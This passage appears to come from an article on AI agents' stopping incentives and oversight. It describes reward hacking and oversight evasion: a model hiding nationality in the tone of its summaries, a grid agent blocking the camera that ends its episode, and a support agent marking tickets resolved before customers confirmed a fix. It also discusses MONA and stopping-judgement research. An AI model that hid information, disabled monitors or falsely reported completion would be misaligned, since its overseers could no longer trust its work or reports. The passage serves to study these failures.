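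The protection also weakens if approval depends on results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. The same behaviour returned under MONA when the researchers based approval on what a second, frozen model decided from the summary. Audit results would have the same effect if overseers used them to approve earlier steps.

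In the third experiment, the agent can prevent the episode from ending when it pushes in a box. The agent moves on a grid, earning 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so the penalty did not discourage the detour.

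*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed that ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. It then tested learned approval signals in place of the ideal one in short pilot runs. The best version showed no cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. With a poor approval signal, an agent may therefore avoid cheating but still fail at its task. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance even with good approval, and do not recommend the method for current systems.

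### Raising the value of continuing

A penalty per turn lowers the continuation value, so removing it weakens the incentive to finish early. The organisers of the human debates penalised only the judge, not the debaters, for extra rounds. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user whose team measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. According to the user, the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is a single report from Reddit, so it illustrates the incentive but can't establish how common the behaviour is.

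Without a penalty on turns, the agent has no reason to stop once the work is done. If the designer has a reliable test of whether the work is done, training can penalise only the turns after the work first passes it. The penalty then discourages extra work without making unfinished work more attractive.

An agent may also stop early because it can't tell that it lacks information. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to recognise this in simulated medical interviews. After each answer from the patient, a separate model tried to diagnose the illness. *CaRT* selected a question that raised that model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, then made a copy of the interview with a less useful question in its place, so that the success rate fell below 30%. It labelled the original "stop" and the copy "continue", and added a written explanation to each.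 The two interviews have the same number of questions, so the trained model can't choose the right label by counting them.

After ordinary training on uniformly sampled interviews, the model stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on the paired examples, its chance of stopping jumped when the diagnosis became clear. On held-out pairs, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time, the full method 66.3%, and a model trained on pairs without explanations 84.9%. The explanations therefore lowered accuracy on this test, though Liu and colleagues found that they improved the model's choice of stopping point in whole interviews. On skin diseases, which were not part of the training, the full method also did better than asking a fixed number of questions, while the untrained and ordinarily trained models did worse.

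This training improves the agent's judgement but does not change its incentives. The labels came from known diagnoses rather than from an overseer the agent could persuade. If an overseer's verdict sets the reward, an agent that knows its evidence is weak can more easily end the episode before the overseer finds out.

### The cost of stopping too late

All of these rules can keep an agent working after it should have stopped. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 complaints about AI agents from Reddit. Of these, 15.4% were about agents that kept running without making progress, and 4.5% were about agents that stopped before finishing. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. These shares don't measure how often each failure occurs, and their ranking did not match what 73 experienced users reported in a survey. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026)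 explains that such loops can continue indefinitely unless a turn limit, timeout or budget stops them, so even a system with careful evidence checks needs a hard limit.

Extra work can also spoil a good result. The project page for *CaRT* gives the example of a patient with chest pain and trouble breathing. A model that answers immediately diagnoses a heart attack. After a question about stress, it correctly diagnoses a panic attack. Further questions reveal that the patient's father had a heart attack, and the model returns to the wrong diagnosis.

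In Shrivastava's experiment, the best draft of each answer scored on average 0.115 more than the sixth draft. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) found that story scores rose only slowly after the third of five editing rounds. *Terminator* trains a small classifier on a reasoning model's internal activity to detect when the model has already produced its final answer, so that the reasoning can end there.

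A stricter judge ends fewer tasks prematurely but wastes more turns on finished work, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a task takes six turns, the judge checks the work after every turn, and its errors are independent. The judge then checks unfinished work five times before it checks finished work. The last two columns give the average loss per task, measured in turns, if a premature ending does as much harm as 10 or 50 wasted turns.

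| Judge | Accepts unfinished work | Refuses finished work | Premature endings | Wasted turns per task | Loss, harm of 10 | Loss, harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 6.7 | 33.6 |
| Strict | 4% | 30% | 18% | 0.35 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Very strict | 1% | 80% | 5% | 3.80 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The strict judge is best when a premature ending is as bad as 10 wasted turns, and the very strict judge is best when a premature ending is as bad as 50. If extra turns could also damage finished work, the very strict judge would look worse in both columns.

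A stricter judge can also weaken or strengthen the agent's incentive to finish early. In the approval example, when rejection is final, the agent prefers to submit a summary once the penalty per turn exceeds a quarter of the gap between the approval rates for full work and summaries. At the original rates, this threshold was 0.0375. A judge who learns to recognise summaries, and approves 85% of full work but only 30% of summaries, raises it to 0.1375. A judge who simply becomes harder to please, and approves 50% of full work and 40% of summaries, lowers it to 0.025, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to submit summaries even though the judge approves fewer of them than before.
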